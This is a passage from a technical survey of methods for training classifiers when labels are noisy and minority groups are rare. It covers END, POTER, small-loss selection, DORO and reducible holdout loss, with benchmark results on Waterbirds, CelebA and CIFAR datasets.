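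Used alone, this loss can make the second problem worse, because it is twice the q = 1 case of the loss that Learning from Failure uses to make a network more biased. END therefore adds a penalty on confident predictions and averages the predictions of several snapshots of the network. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 81.8% with the new loss and the penalty, 57.0% with the loss alone, 45.9% with the penalty alone and 71.6% with neither.

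END's score barely changes with label noise, but on clean data it is 82.8%, lower than Just Train Twice's. END also cannot distinguish a rare example from an ambiguous one, since a well-calibrated model makes uncertain predictions for both. Oh and colleagues suggest separating uncertainty due to noisy data from uncertainty about the model's parameters.

END also helped with real measurement errors, in a dataset of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. It lowered the worst group's squared error from 0.86 to 0.79, while oversampling the 500 examples with the highest losses raised it to 1.20.

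### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues leave RAD and SELF unchanged but correct the labels first. They give each retraining example the majority label among its k nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. This works if the neighbours mostly share the example's true class and their labels are wrong independently. At 30% noise, the majority label among five such neighbours is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 2.6% for 21 neighbours. Noisier data therefore needs more neighbours, but too many will include examples from the other class.

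With this step, RAD's score rose from 19.5% to 86.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise, and from 0% to 79.5% on CelebA. However, the correction relies on good features, and these came from a network trained on clean labels. When Jo and colleagues trained the whole network on noisy labels, the same method scored 68.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise.

### Weighting by a clean reference set

POTER, Jo and colleagues' method, compares the training images with correctly labelled reference images by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Within each recorded class, the training images and the reference images each have a total mass of 1. Moving mass from training image i to reference image j costs

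C_ij = ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(x′ⱼ)‖²,

where φ gives the image's features in a network pretrained on ImageNet. The solution also gives the value fᵢ that sets each training image's weight. It measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more mass.

The method compares a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird with real waterbirds. The landbird's features are far from theirs, so its mass would have to move a long way, and it gets a small weight. The weight does not depend on the training loss, and the features come from a network that was not trained on the noisy bird labels.

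When Jo and colleagues weighted training images only by their distance to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds labels was 76.7%, compared with 90.9% for POTER. Many similar training images can be close to the same few reference images. In optimal transport, they have to share the limited mass of those reference images, so an over-represented kind of image gets less weight.

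The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. All of these methods also use group annotations on validation images to choose settings. Oh et al. do not state whether those images had clean labels.

| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Other clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | None |
| Neighbour relabelling and RAD, clean features | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% | The labels used to train the network |
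| Neighbour relabelling and RAD, noisy features | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% | None |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% | Reference images with class and group labels |

On CelebA at 30% noise, POTER scored 78.2%, almost the same as END's 77.8%. The advantage of a clean reference set therefore depends on the data.

For the tests with symmetric noise, the reference set has equal numbers of images with matching and mismatching backgrounds, which on Waterbirds takes nearly all of the 1,199 validation images. In separate tests without added training noise, the reference set contained only the 599 minority images. Cutting it to about 60 images lowered worst-group accuracy by just 1.1 points. Flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered worst-group accuracy to 82.5%, even though about 60% of the reference images labelled as waterbirds were then actually landbirds. Jo and colleagues leave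 open what happens when a group is missing from the reference set.

### Noise inside the minority groups

Symmetric noise is a convenient test, but real annotators may make more mistakes on unusual examples. Jo and colleagues therefore flipped labels only in the minority groups, which are the two groups with mismatched backgrounds in Waterbirds and blond men in CelebA. The table shows worst-group accuracy at six noise rates within those groups.

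| Method | Benchmark | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour relabelling and RAD | Waterbirds | 88.1% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| POTER | Waterbirds | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| Neighbour relabelling and RAD | CelebA | 79.4% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| POTER | CelebA | 90.6% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 84.8% |

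This can happen even when very few labels are wrong. On Waterbirds, 60% of the minority images is 144 images, or 3% of the training set, so a random sample of labels would contain few errors.

Neighbour relabelling fails because it relies on most labels in any neighbourhood being correct. If 60% of an image's neighbours have the wrong label, a vote among 21 of them is wrong 83% of the time, so relabelling adds errors. The flipped labels also agree with the background shortcut, since most of the waterbirds on land (34 of 56) are labelled as landbirds. Looking for high losses will not find these mistakes, because a network that relies on the background has a low loss on them. POTER does better because its reference images provide correct labels from outside the training set.

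### Sending suspect labels back to people

The most direct repair is to have people check the suspicious labels. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank examples for checking by

Φ = loss on the recorded label − entropy of the prediction.

The first term is high for labels that look wrong. Subtracting the second term moves ambiguous examples down the list, because annotators may need many votes to agree on them. In the two-image table above, the mislabelled landbird scores 4.55 and the uncertain waterbird 0.11. Annotators label the top example repeatedly until one label has a majority, then do the same for the next example, and continue down the list until the budget runs out.

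The error set is better used for finding wrong labels. If annotators checked all 672 of its images in the earlier Waterbirds example, they could correct 456 of the 480 wrong labels, while checking 672 random images would find about 67. Retrieval researchers relabel suspect negatives for a similar reason. Small-loss selection and DORO instead avoid high-loss examples, so they can lose the 216 correctly labelled minority images along with the mislabelled ones.

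Bernhardt and colleagues simulated relabelling on CIFAR10H, a set of 10,000 images with about 51 human labels each, by drawing new labels from those that people had given. With 30% noise in the training labels, an ordinary network's accuracy was 64.1%. Relabelling about a third of the images raised it to 68.4%, or to 70.9% when a network pretrained without labels chose the images. Training on clean labels gave 73.6%. When an ordinary network ranked the images for checking, making 90% of the labels correct took 2.5 times fewer new labels than random checking on CIFAR10H and three times fewer on chest X-rays. These experiments measured average accuracy, so the effect on worst-group accuracy is still unknown.

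This approach needs no clean data at the start, but it requires paying annotators for new labels. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend spending the budget on the evaluation data first. In one test, 40% of both the training and validation labels were wrong, with mistakes more likely on confusing images. Two models had true accuracies of 69.9% and 65.8%, but they scored 45.9% and 46.5% on the noisy validation labels, so the worse model ranked first. After 10% of the validation set was relabelled, the two models scored almost the same, and after 20%, the better model led by 0.6 points. This matters for upweighting because every method in this section uses validation data to choose its settings.

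People can correct only the labels that the ranking selects for review. When the noise was random, 97.5% of the selected validation images were mislabelled, compared with 86.8% when the noise depended on the image. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that a model can learn consistent labelling mistakes and then fail to flag them. In the Waterbirds example, a model that relies on the background would rank the 24 minority images with flipped labels near the bottom of the list, so finding them would take a random check within each group or a model that does not rely on the background.

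## Why do methods for noisy labels keep the low-loss examples instead?

Researchers who work on label noise often train on the examples with the lowest losses, rather than upweighting hard ones, because low-loss examples are the most likely to have correct labels. They drop or relabel the others. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many methods are still based on this rule, known as small-loss selection. It protects a network from wrong labels but can also remove the rare examples that upweighting is meant to help.

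### Patterns before exceptions

Small-loss selection relies on networks tending to learn correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in a dataset of handwritten digits. Validation accuracy peaked while the networks still misclassified many training images, then fell as they fitted the random labels. Dropout slowed this memorisation more than the other kinds of regularisation tested, and reduced validation accuracy only slightly.

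*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) attributes this order to the gradient, which the correctly labelled examples dominate early on. Suppose 100 similar photographs show cats, and 80 have the label "cat" and 20 the label "dog". Under cross-entropy, each photograph pulls the network's score towards its recorded label with a force of 1 minus the probability of that label. When the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the net pull towards "cat" is

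80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30.

At a probability of 0.8, it is 80 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.8 = 0. After that, the features that the photographs share cannot lower the loss any further, so the network can fit the 20 wrong labels only by memorising details of individual photographs. Before it memorises them, the loss is 0.22 on a correct label and 1.61 on a wrong one, so correct and wrong labels are easy to separate. Once it has memorised everything, both losses are close to zero.

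Real labelling mistakes are harder to separate from correct labels than random mistakes are. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks memorise human labelling errors more easily than artificial errors at the same noise level, because people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. In the example above, if annotators had labelled 60 of the 100 cats as dogs, the shared pattern would have favoured the wrong label from the start.

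### Self-paced learning, Co-teaching and DivideMix

Training on low-loss examples is older than its use against label noise in deep networks. In 2010, Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed self-paced learning, which chooses the parameters and the training examples together:

min over θ and v of Σᵢ vᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) − λ Σᵢ vᵢ, where each vᵢ is 0 or 1.

Including example i adds ℓᵢ − λ to the objective, so the best choice is to include it whenever its loss ℓᵢ is below λ. Training alternates between choosing examples and updating the parameters, and λ rises until every example is included. The method aimed to find a better solution by starting with easy examples, and it only postponed the hard ones.

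Co-teaching, from 2018, starts with all the examples and keeps fewer as training goes on. Two networks with different random starting points train on the same batches:

1. Each network computes the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects the examples with the lowest losses.
3. Each network takes a training step on the examples that the other one selected.

Yue and Jha (2022) explain in *CTRL* that the selected fraction falls from 1 to 1 − τ, where τ depends on the estimated noise rate. With τ = 0.2 and batches of 128, each network eventually trains on about 102 examples per batch. The networks exchange selections because a network that has fitted a wrong label has a low loss on that example and would keep selecting it, while the other network may not have made the same mistake.

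DivideMix, from 2020, estimates the split from the losses themselves. It fits a mixture of two bell curves to them, one for low losses and one for high, whereas an earlier method used beta distributions, as *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution* (2022) notes. The probability that an example with loss ℓ has a correct label is then

π₁N₁(ℓ) / (π₁N₁(ℓ) + π₂N₂(ℓ)),

where N₁ and N₂ are the low-loss and high-loss curves and π₁ and π₂ are their shares of the data. If the low-loss curve has a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.2 and 80% of the data, and the high-loss curve has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, this probability is 99% at a loss of 0.5 and 5% at a loss of 1. DivideMix keeps the labels of the probably correct examples and treats the others as unlabelled images, for which the networks supply new labels.

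In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images in nine classes. They added either symmetric noise or image-dependent noise, which draws each wrong label from the classes that are plausible for that image according to a trained network's predictions. In the table, "selected" is the test accuracy after the training pass with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels, and "final" is the average test accuracy over the last few passes.

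| Noise | Ordinary, selected | Ordinary, final | Co-teaching, selected | Co-teaching, final | DivideMix, selected | DivideMix, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 91.3% | 84.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Image-dependent, 20% | 93.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 92.9% | 90.3% |
| Image-dependent, 50% | 76.3% | 56.5% | 89.6% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 82.4% |

Small-loss selection helps most when training runs too long. At 50% symmetric noise, ordinary training ended at 52.3% accuracy and Co-teaching at 82.8%. When early stopping selected the models using validation data with noisy labels, ordinary training did better, at 93.0% compared with 87.7% for Co-teaching. Early stopping was not enough at 50% image-dependent noise, where Co-teaching's selected model was 13 points better than ordinary training's.

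### The cost of each rule

Suppose 1,000 training examples have the following losses partway through training. The last two columns show the number of examples of each kind that two opposite rules would use.

| Kind of example | Number | Loss | Highest-loss 10% | Lowest-loss 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct label | 900 | 0.1 | 0 | 900 |
| Rare, correct label | 50 | 2.0 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 50 | 4.0 | 50 | 0 |

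Training only on the highest-loss examples raises the share of rare examples from 5% to 50%, but it also raises the share of wrongly labeled examples from 5% to 50%. Keeping only the lowest-loss examples removes every wrong label, along with every rare example.

Small-loss selection can also strengthen a shortcut. In the earlier example, 10% of the Waterbirds labels are wrong and a first model predicts from the background alone. Keeping its low-loss images leaves 4,123, of which only 24 (0.6%) have wrong labels. But the rule discards all 216 correctly labelled minority images, and the 24 mislabelled images it keeps have labels that match their backgrounds, so the background predicts the label perfectly in the selected data. Relabelling the discarded images with this model's predictions, roughly as DivideMix does, would make matters worse, because every waterbird on land would then be labelled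 a landbird.

### Rare classes in practice

The same problem occurs in long-tailed datasets, which have a few common classes and many rare ones. Networks learn the common classes first and mistake rare examples for common ones, so a high loss on a rare-class example is weak evidence that its label is wrong (*Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise*, 2021). *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) found that after ten epochs on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 with symmetric label noise, mislabelled images in the most common class tended to have lower losses than correctly labelled images in the rarest class. A single loss cut-off would therefore keep many wrong labels and drop many correct ones. Ma and colleagues also report that class imbalance affects how well sample-selection methods perform on medical images.

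Comparing losses only within each recorded class protects rare classes, but not a minority group that is a small part of a common class. On the long-tailed CIFAR-10 data, wrong labels tended to have higher losses than correct ones within a class, so the paper fits a separate two-part mixture to each class. Ma and colleagues also use class-specific thresholds, as part of a set of changes that improved semi-supervised methods on medical datasets with real labelling errors. In the Waterbirds example, though, the high-loss images recorded as waterbirds would be about 50 real waterbirds on land and 350 mislabelled landbirds on land, and a cut-off within that class would still drop both groups.

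*Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) instead proposes occasionally training on examples that are rarely selected. If an example is rare but correctly labelled, training on it should lower its loss. The method also averages each loss over several training steps, so that one unusually low value does not make a wrong label look correct.

### DORO: drop the top, then concentrate on the rest

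Zhai and colleagues combine the two rules in DORO, which assumes that the very highest losses come from outliers and the next highest from neglected groups. It has two settings: ε, the fraction of examples to ignore, and α, the fraction of the remaining examples to concentrate on. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch and sort them.
2. Ignore the fraction ε with the highest losses.
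3. Compute CVaR over the hardest fraction α of the remaining examples.
4. Update the network to lower this value.

A variant uses the chi-square objective in the third step. With ε = 0, DORO is the same as the original method.

In the 1,000-example table, DORO with ε = 0.05 removes the 50 examples with wrong labels. With α = 0.1, it then trains on the hardest 95 of the remaining 950, which are all 50 rare examples and 45 common ones. This ideal result depends on the wrong labels having higher losses than the rare examples. If the rare examples had the higher losses, DORO would discard them and train on the wrong labels. In the Waterbirds example, the model's errors include 456 examples with wrong labels and 216 with correct ones, all with similar losses. Dropping 480 of them at random would remove about 326 wrong labels and 154 correct ones, and 68% of the remaining errors would still have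 wrong labels.

To test whether outliers cause CVaR and the chi-square method to do badly, Zhai and colleagues used COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, with 5,049 training examples. Five times, they trained a new network with ERM and removed the 200 examples with the highest losses. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both methods became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which barely affected ERM but clearly made the other two methods less accurate and less stable.

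The label-flipping test is good evidence that wrong labels do more harm to methods that concentrate on high-loss examples. The removal test is less able to isolate the effect of wrong labels. ERM is only about 69% accurate on COMPAS, so many of the 1,000 removed examples were probably accurate records of people whose behaviour was hard to predict. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove some sound examples.

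DORO raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets they tested:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

CVaR on CelebA gained the most, 5.8 points. The chi-square version gained only 0.5 points on CelebA, well within the uncertainty, and its average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. Training became steadier but still fluctuated more than with ERM. For CVaR on CelebA, for example, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between passes fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points.

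DORO's performance is sensitive to ε. On CelebA with α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.005 and fell at larger values. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of the data are outliers. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so an ε only slightly above the best value could in principle exclude that whole group. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings using group annotations on the validation set, although DORO is otherwise designed to work without them.

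### What DORO's guarantees cover

Zhai and colleagues prove that if a fraction ε of the training data is arbitrary, the worst group's loss on clean data is at most three times the larger of the DORO objective and

(σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where α is the smallest group's share and σ² is a limit on the average squared loss. For α = 0.008 and ε = 0.005, the second quantity alone allows a worst-group loss of 27σ. The guarantee is therefore weak for the small groups that most need it.

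They also prove that the model with the lowest DORO objective has a CVaR on clean data close to the best possible. However, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) object that the algorithm is not guaranteed to find that model. Their counterexample is estimating the centre of a cloud of points under squared error. With α = 1, DORO drops the points farthest from the current estimate and averages the rest.

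Suppose the clean points follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. For large d, almost all of them lie about √d from the centre. The outliers all sit at one point, also √d from the centre. If the algorithm starts at the average of all the data, the outliers pull its first estimate towards them. The points farthest from that estimate are clean ones on the opposite side, so DORO drops those and the estimate moves closer to the outliers. The error is at least ε√d, which grows with the dimension and equals 1 when ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000.

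They also criticise the theorem's assumptions, which limit the size of the losses, whereas robust statistics usually makes assumptions about the data directly. In this task, DORO's theorem gives an error proportional to ε^(1/4), while existing methods achieve ε^(3/4) under comparable assumptions. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.32 and 0.03, ignoring constants. They conclude that DORO's algorithm is a heuristic. Their own algorithm is guaranteed only for linear models with certain convex losses and limited changes in the inputs, so it does not replace DORO for neural networks with unknown groups.

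### More information than a single loss

How an example's loss changes during training may separate rare examples from wrong labels better than its loss at one moment. Yue and Jha trained a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, with 17% of the labels wrong. The average loss fell steadily for examples with correct labels, but for those with wrong labels it stayed roughly constant for a long time, until the network began to memorise them.

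Their method, CTRL, records every example's loss after each pass, caps extreme values and smooths the resulting curves. Within each recorded class, it sorts the curves into two or three clusters and marks the examples with the highest losses as mislabelled. It can also do this separately for different stages of training and combine the results by voting. The researchers then remove the marked examples and train a new network. They report that this can raise class-balanced accuracy by more than 10% when about 20% of the labels are wrong. This measure counts rare and common classes equally, but it can rise even if accuracy falls on some rare classes.

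Examples from rare groups within a class may also look mislabelled. In Nam and colleagues' coloured digits, for example, the loss on unusually coloured images rose before it fell. The loss on a rare example can therefore resemble the loss on a mislabelled one for much of training, and the two can be told apart by their loss only if the network learns the rare pattern before it memorises the wrong labels.

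Another way to use an example's training history is to count its forgetting events, the times the network misclassifies it after getting it right. Toneva and colleagues introduced this measure in 2018 and found that mislabelled examples were among the most often forgotten, but unusual examples with correct labels are also easy to forget. Data maps, which Swayamdipta and colleagues used to find mislabelled puzzles, plot the average probability the network gives an example's recorded label against how much that probability varies between passes. The probability varies most for ambiguous examples. It tends to stay low throughout for mislabelled examples, but also for difficult examples with correct labels.

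Comparing the predictions of several networks gives mixed results. Co-teaching+, a later version of Co-teaching, trains only on examples where its two networks disagree. In Ma and colleagues' test with 50% image-dependent noise, its selected model scored 81.3%, against 89.6% for Co-teaching. Confident learning trains several networks, each on part of the data, and checks each label against the predictions of a network that did not train on it. This prevents memorisation from hiding a wrong label, but the networks may all learn the same shortcut and reject the same rare examples.

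### Can high-loss training survive label noise?

In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue that training on high losses is less fragile than this suggests. Their method, CreDRO, trains several networks, each on a different fraction of every batch, taking the highest-loss examples first. With five networks, the fractions are evenly spaced from 50% to 100%. CreDRO uses the disagreement between the networks as a measure of uncertainty.

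An experiment on CIFAR-10 with added symmetric label noise compared CreDRO with a version that selects examples at random. The table gives the accuracy of individual networks on the clean test set. For the ordinary ensemble, it gives the average over the five networks.

| Wrong labels | Hardest half | Random half | All examples, within CreDRO | Ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.4% | 88.8% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
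| 20% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 84.4% |

Training on the hardest half did no harm at either noise rate, and at 20% noise it was 1.6 points better than training on everything. CreDRO was also better than random selection at detecting images from other datasets. For photographs of house numbers at 20% noise, CreDRO scored 88.9% and random selection scored 83.8%, where chance is 50%.

Wang and colleagues suggest, but don't establish, that selection by loss favours minority examples because their losses are consistently high, while wrong labels produce erratic losses. The tests use CIFAR-10, which has classes of equal size and no named minority groups, and they measure average accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images. Yue and Jha's loss curves are also evidence against the explanation, since the average loss on wrong labels stayed high for most of training.

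A simpler explanation is that half of a batch is large enough to contain mostly correct labels. With 20% noise, even if every wrong label fell in the hardest half, 60% of the labels there would still be correct. The wrong labels would also be spread over nine classes, so no single wrong class would dominate. The Waterbirds error set, by contrast, had only two classes, and 68% of its labels were wrong. CreDRO's result therefore supports mild concentration on high losses under random noise, but it is not evidence that small error sets or a low α in CVaR would be safe.

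### Finding wrong labels after the network has memorised them

All of these methods need information from before the network memorises the wrong labels, or from additional networks. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the gradients of a single fully trained network can still be used to find many of the wrong labels.

An example's gradient shows how its loss would change the network's parameters. The gradient shrinks as the network fits the label, but its pattern across the parameters largely survives. If g is the gradient for an example with label y, its normalised pattern is

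q(y) = |g(y)| / (the sum of the absolute entries of g(y)).

The method computes the average pattern for each recorded class and finds the other class that the example most resembles. It then recomputes the example's pattern with that class as the label, and flags the example if the new pattern fits better than the old one. A cat labelled as a dog combines the features of a cat with the error signal for a dog, so its pattern fits neither class well until the label changes to "cat".

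The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with the least accurate set of human labels, 40.2% of which were wrong. After the networks had fitted at least 99% of these wrong labels, the pattern ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 73% to 76% for the loss. The rule flagged 72% of the wrong labels with one network design and 61% with another, and 97% to 98% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On CIFAR-100, it flagged only 45% and 31% of the wrong labels.

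Across 22 noisy image settings, removing the flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy by an average of 11.6 points, while removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points. Anyone who controls the training run can more easily save a copy of the network after two passes through the training data and use its loss to find wrong labels. That loss alone identified them almost as well.

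These gains in overall accuracy do not show whether the method keeps examples from rare groups. A correctly labelled waterbird on land also has features that are unusual for its label, so its pattern may fit the landbirds better. In a sample of 5,000 images with 40.2% wrong labels, finding 72% of the wrong labels at 97% precision means also flagging about 45 correct ones. A group as rare as waterbirds on land would have only about 58 images in that sample, so these mistakes could remove most of it.

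## Can a model trained on held-out data tell which hard examples are worth learning?

A high loss can mean that an example is rare or that its label is wrong, and one network's loss isn't enough to distinguish the two. A second network trained on separate data may help. If it predicts the label well, the label follows a pattern that also appears in other data, so the first network should be able to learn it. If the second network also predicts the label poorly, the label may be wrong. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) uses this comparison to choose training examples. It ranks them by reducible holdout loss, which is an example's current loss minus its loss under a model trained on held-out data.

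### Deriving the rule

The aim is to train on whichever candidate would most lower the loss on a held-out set. Training on every candidate in turn to find out would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Let D be the data the network has already trained on, H the held-out set with inputs X and labels Y, and (x, y) a candidate. If inputs without labels carry no information about other labels, then

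p(Y | X, D, x, y) = p(Y | X, D) × p(y | x, D, H) / p(y | x, D).

The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. Taking logarithms therefore gives the amount by which learning the candidate lowers the total held-out loss:

ℓ(y | x; D) − ℓ(y | x; D, H).

Training on a candidate example reduces the total loss on the held-out data by the same amount that training on the held-out data reduces the loss on the candidate. If adding the held-out data to the training set would cut the candidate's loss from 2.3 to 0.4, then adding the candidate would cut the total held-out loss by 1.9.

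This result assumes exact Bayesian inference, which is infeasible for neural networks. Mindermann and colleagues make three approximations:

1. They train a single network by gradient descent, with one step per batch.
2. They take the second loss from a model trained only on H, instead of on D and H together. This holdout model stays fixed, so they compute its loss on each example only once.
3. They make the holdout model smaller than the network it guides.

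A test of the approximations compared their scores with those from a nearly exact version, which retrained five networks to convergence after every step. The data were handwritten digits with duplicates and 10% wrong labels. The rank correlation with the nearly exact scores was 0.76 after the first approximation, 0.63 after the second and 0.51 after the third. Some of this decline occurs because the networks train on different examples and become less similar.

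The second approximation, keeping the holdout model fixed, can even improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, accuracy was 88.6% with a fixed holdout model and 86.1% with one that kept training on the selected examples. Those examples were chosen to train the main network, and the holdout model became less accurate as it trained on them.

### One training step

Before the main training starts, the holdout model computes and stores its loss on every training example. Each step then works as follows:

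1. Draw 320 training examples at random.
2. Compute the current network's loss on each.
3. Subtract the stored holdout losses.
4. Train on the 32 examples with the highest results.

Choosing all 32 at once assumes that training on one has little effect on the scores of the others. The table shows how the rule would score five invented examples.

| Example | Current loss | Holdout loss | Reducible loss |
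|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Rare but learnable | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Mislabelled | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Ambiguous | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Minority group, holdout model also wrong | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Among the first four examples, only the rare but learnable one has a high reducible loss. Selecting the example with the highest current loss would instead pick the mislabelled one, and small-loss selection would pick the one already learnt.

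### Tests with wrong labels

Mindermann and colleagues tested the rule on three image datasets, with and without random label noise in 10% of the training examples. One of the datasets, CINIC-10, has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more images. The table gives final test accuracy for four ways of choosing examples.

| Data | Random | Highest current loss | Lowest holdout loss | Highest reducible loss |
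|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 60% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 85% | 28% | 62% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 43% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 50% | 4% | 43% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 80% | 36% | 60% | 83% |
| CINIC-10, noisy | 78% | 16% | 64% | 82% |

The selection rule needs both losses. Selecting by current loss alone favours mislabelled examples, and selecting by holdout loss alone keeps choosing examples that the network has already learnt. With 10% label noise, a batch of 320 candidates contains about 32 mislabelled examples. Only 32 candidates are selected for training, so selecting by current loss can fill almost the whole training batch with mislabelled examples. Mindermann and colleagues found that the examples selected by current loss were overwhelmingly mislabelled, while their rule chose mislabelled examples less often than random selection did, even with a small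 holdout model.

The gains over random selection are partly due to extra data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every method trained on half of the training set, but only the new rule also used the other half, through its holdout model. In a fairer test, the researchers trained two holdout models on separate halves of the full training set, and each scored the half it had not seen. The gain on CIFAR-100 then shrank from 7 points to 0.3 (68.1% compared with 67.8%). The gain was 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CINIC-10.

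### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose the last example in the table of scores is a waterbird on land, and both models classify birds by their backgrounds. Its reducible loss is 0.1, the same as the mislabelled example's, so the rule skips an example that worst-group training should emphasise. This case is realistic because a random tenth of the Waterbirds training set would contain only about six waterbirds on land, so a holdout model trained on it would probably rely on the background too.

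The rule is still working as derived, because it aims to lower the average loss on held-out data and a rare group contributes little to that average. Mindermann and colleagues consider the low priority it gives to unusual examples an advantage. They leave open how the rule affects minority groups, which it might also favour because networks learn majority groups sooner. They suggest training the holdout model on unbiased data. If a group-balanced held-out set reduced the holdout loss on the waterbird from 2.9 to 0.5, the waterbird's score would rise to 2.5, the highest in the table.

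The available evidence concerns rare classes. Mindermann and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-100 in which 80 of the 100 classes kept 6% of their images. Compared with random selection, selecting by current loss chose more images from these rare classes, and selecting by reducible loss chose somewhat fewer.

Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy on the worst class. For each class, their method, REDUCR, trains a holdout model that gives that class extra weight. It then raises the scores of examples that should help the worst-performing classes, using weight updates much like those of group DRO.

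| Dataset | Random | Highest current loss | Highest reducible loss | REDUCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 78.8% | 83.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 64.7% | 64.8% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 17.6% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| Clothing-1M | 39.2% | 40.4% | 27.8% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI | 74.7% | 74.6% | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Quora question pairs | 73.2% | 80.0% | 78.2% | 86.6% |

Clothing-1M contains more than a million clothing photographs from the web, with noisy labels and classes of unequal size. On this dataset, selecting by reducible loss raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 71.1% but lowered worst-class accuracy by 11.5 points. The size of the drop is uncertain because the standard deviation over five runs was 10.2 points. On the other five datasets, the same rule improved worst-class accuracy compared with random selection.

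Neither paper tests groups defined by a spurious correlation, so the neglect of waterbirds on land is inferred from the formula. REDUCR would not prevent this neglect without group annotations, because it protects only the labeled classes.

### Fewer steps, but dearer ones

The largest speed-up was on Clothing-1M, where Mindermann and colleagues' rule needed 2 epochs, or passes through the data, to match the best accuracy that random selection reached in 50. Its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for random selection. Averaged over several network designs, the rule took 18 times fewer steps. The researchers used the same holdout model for every run, and it was only 62.2% accurate.

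Each step takes more computation, however, because the network has to score ten candidates for every example it trains on. Computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a full training step, so each step with scoring takes about 4.3 times as much computation as one without. On Clothing-1M, the rule still needed 2.7 times less computation in total, including training the holdout model. On the clean versions of CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, it reached the higher of two target accuracies in 1.7 and 2.6 times fewer steps, respectively, which does not make up for the extra computation per step. Other machines can do the scoring in parallel, so training may finish sooner even when it uses more computation.

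In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) compared the rule with ordinary training for equal computing time. They trained a 120-million-parameter language model similar to BERT on web text, then fine-tuned it on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. After 6 hours of pretraining, the average GLUE score was 75.7 with the rule and 77.1 without it. After 24 hours, the scores were 77.8 and 78.3. The rule had an advantage in this test, since its computing time didn't include the 6 hours spent training the holdout model.

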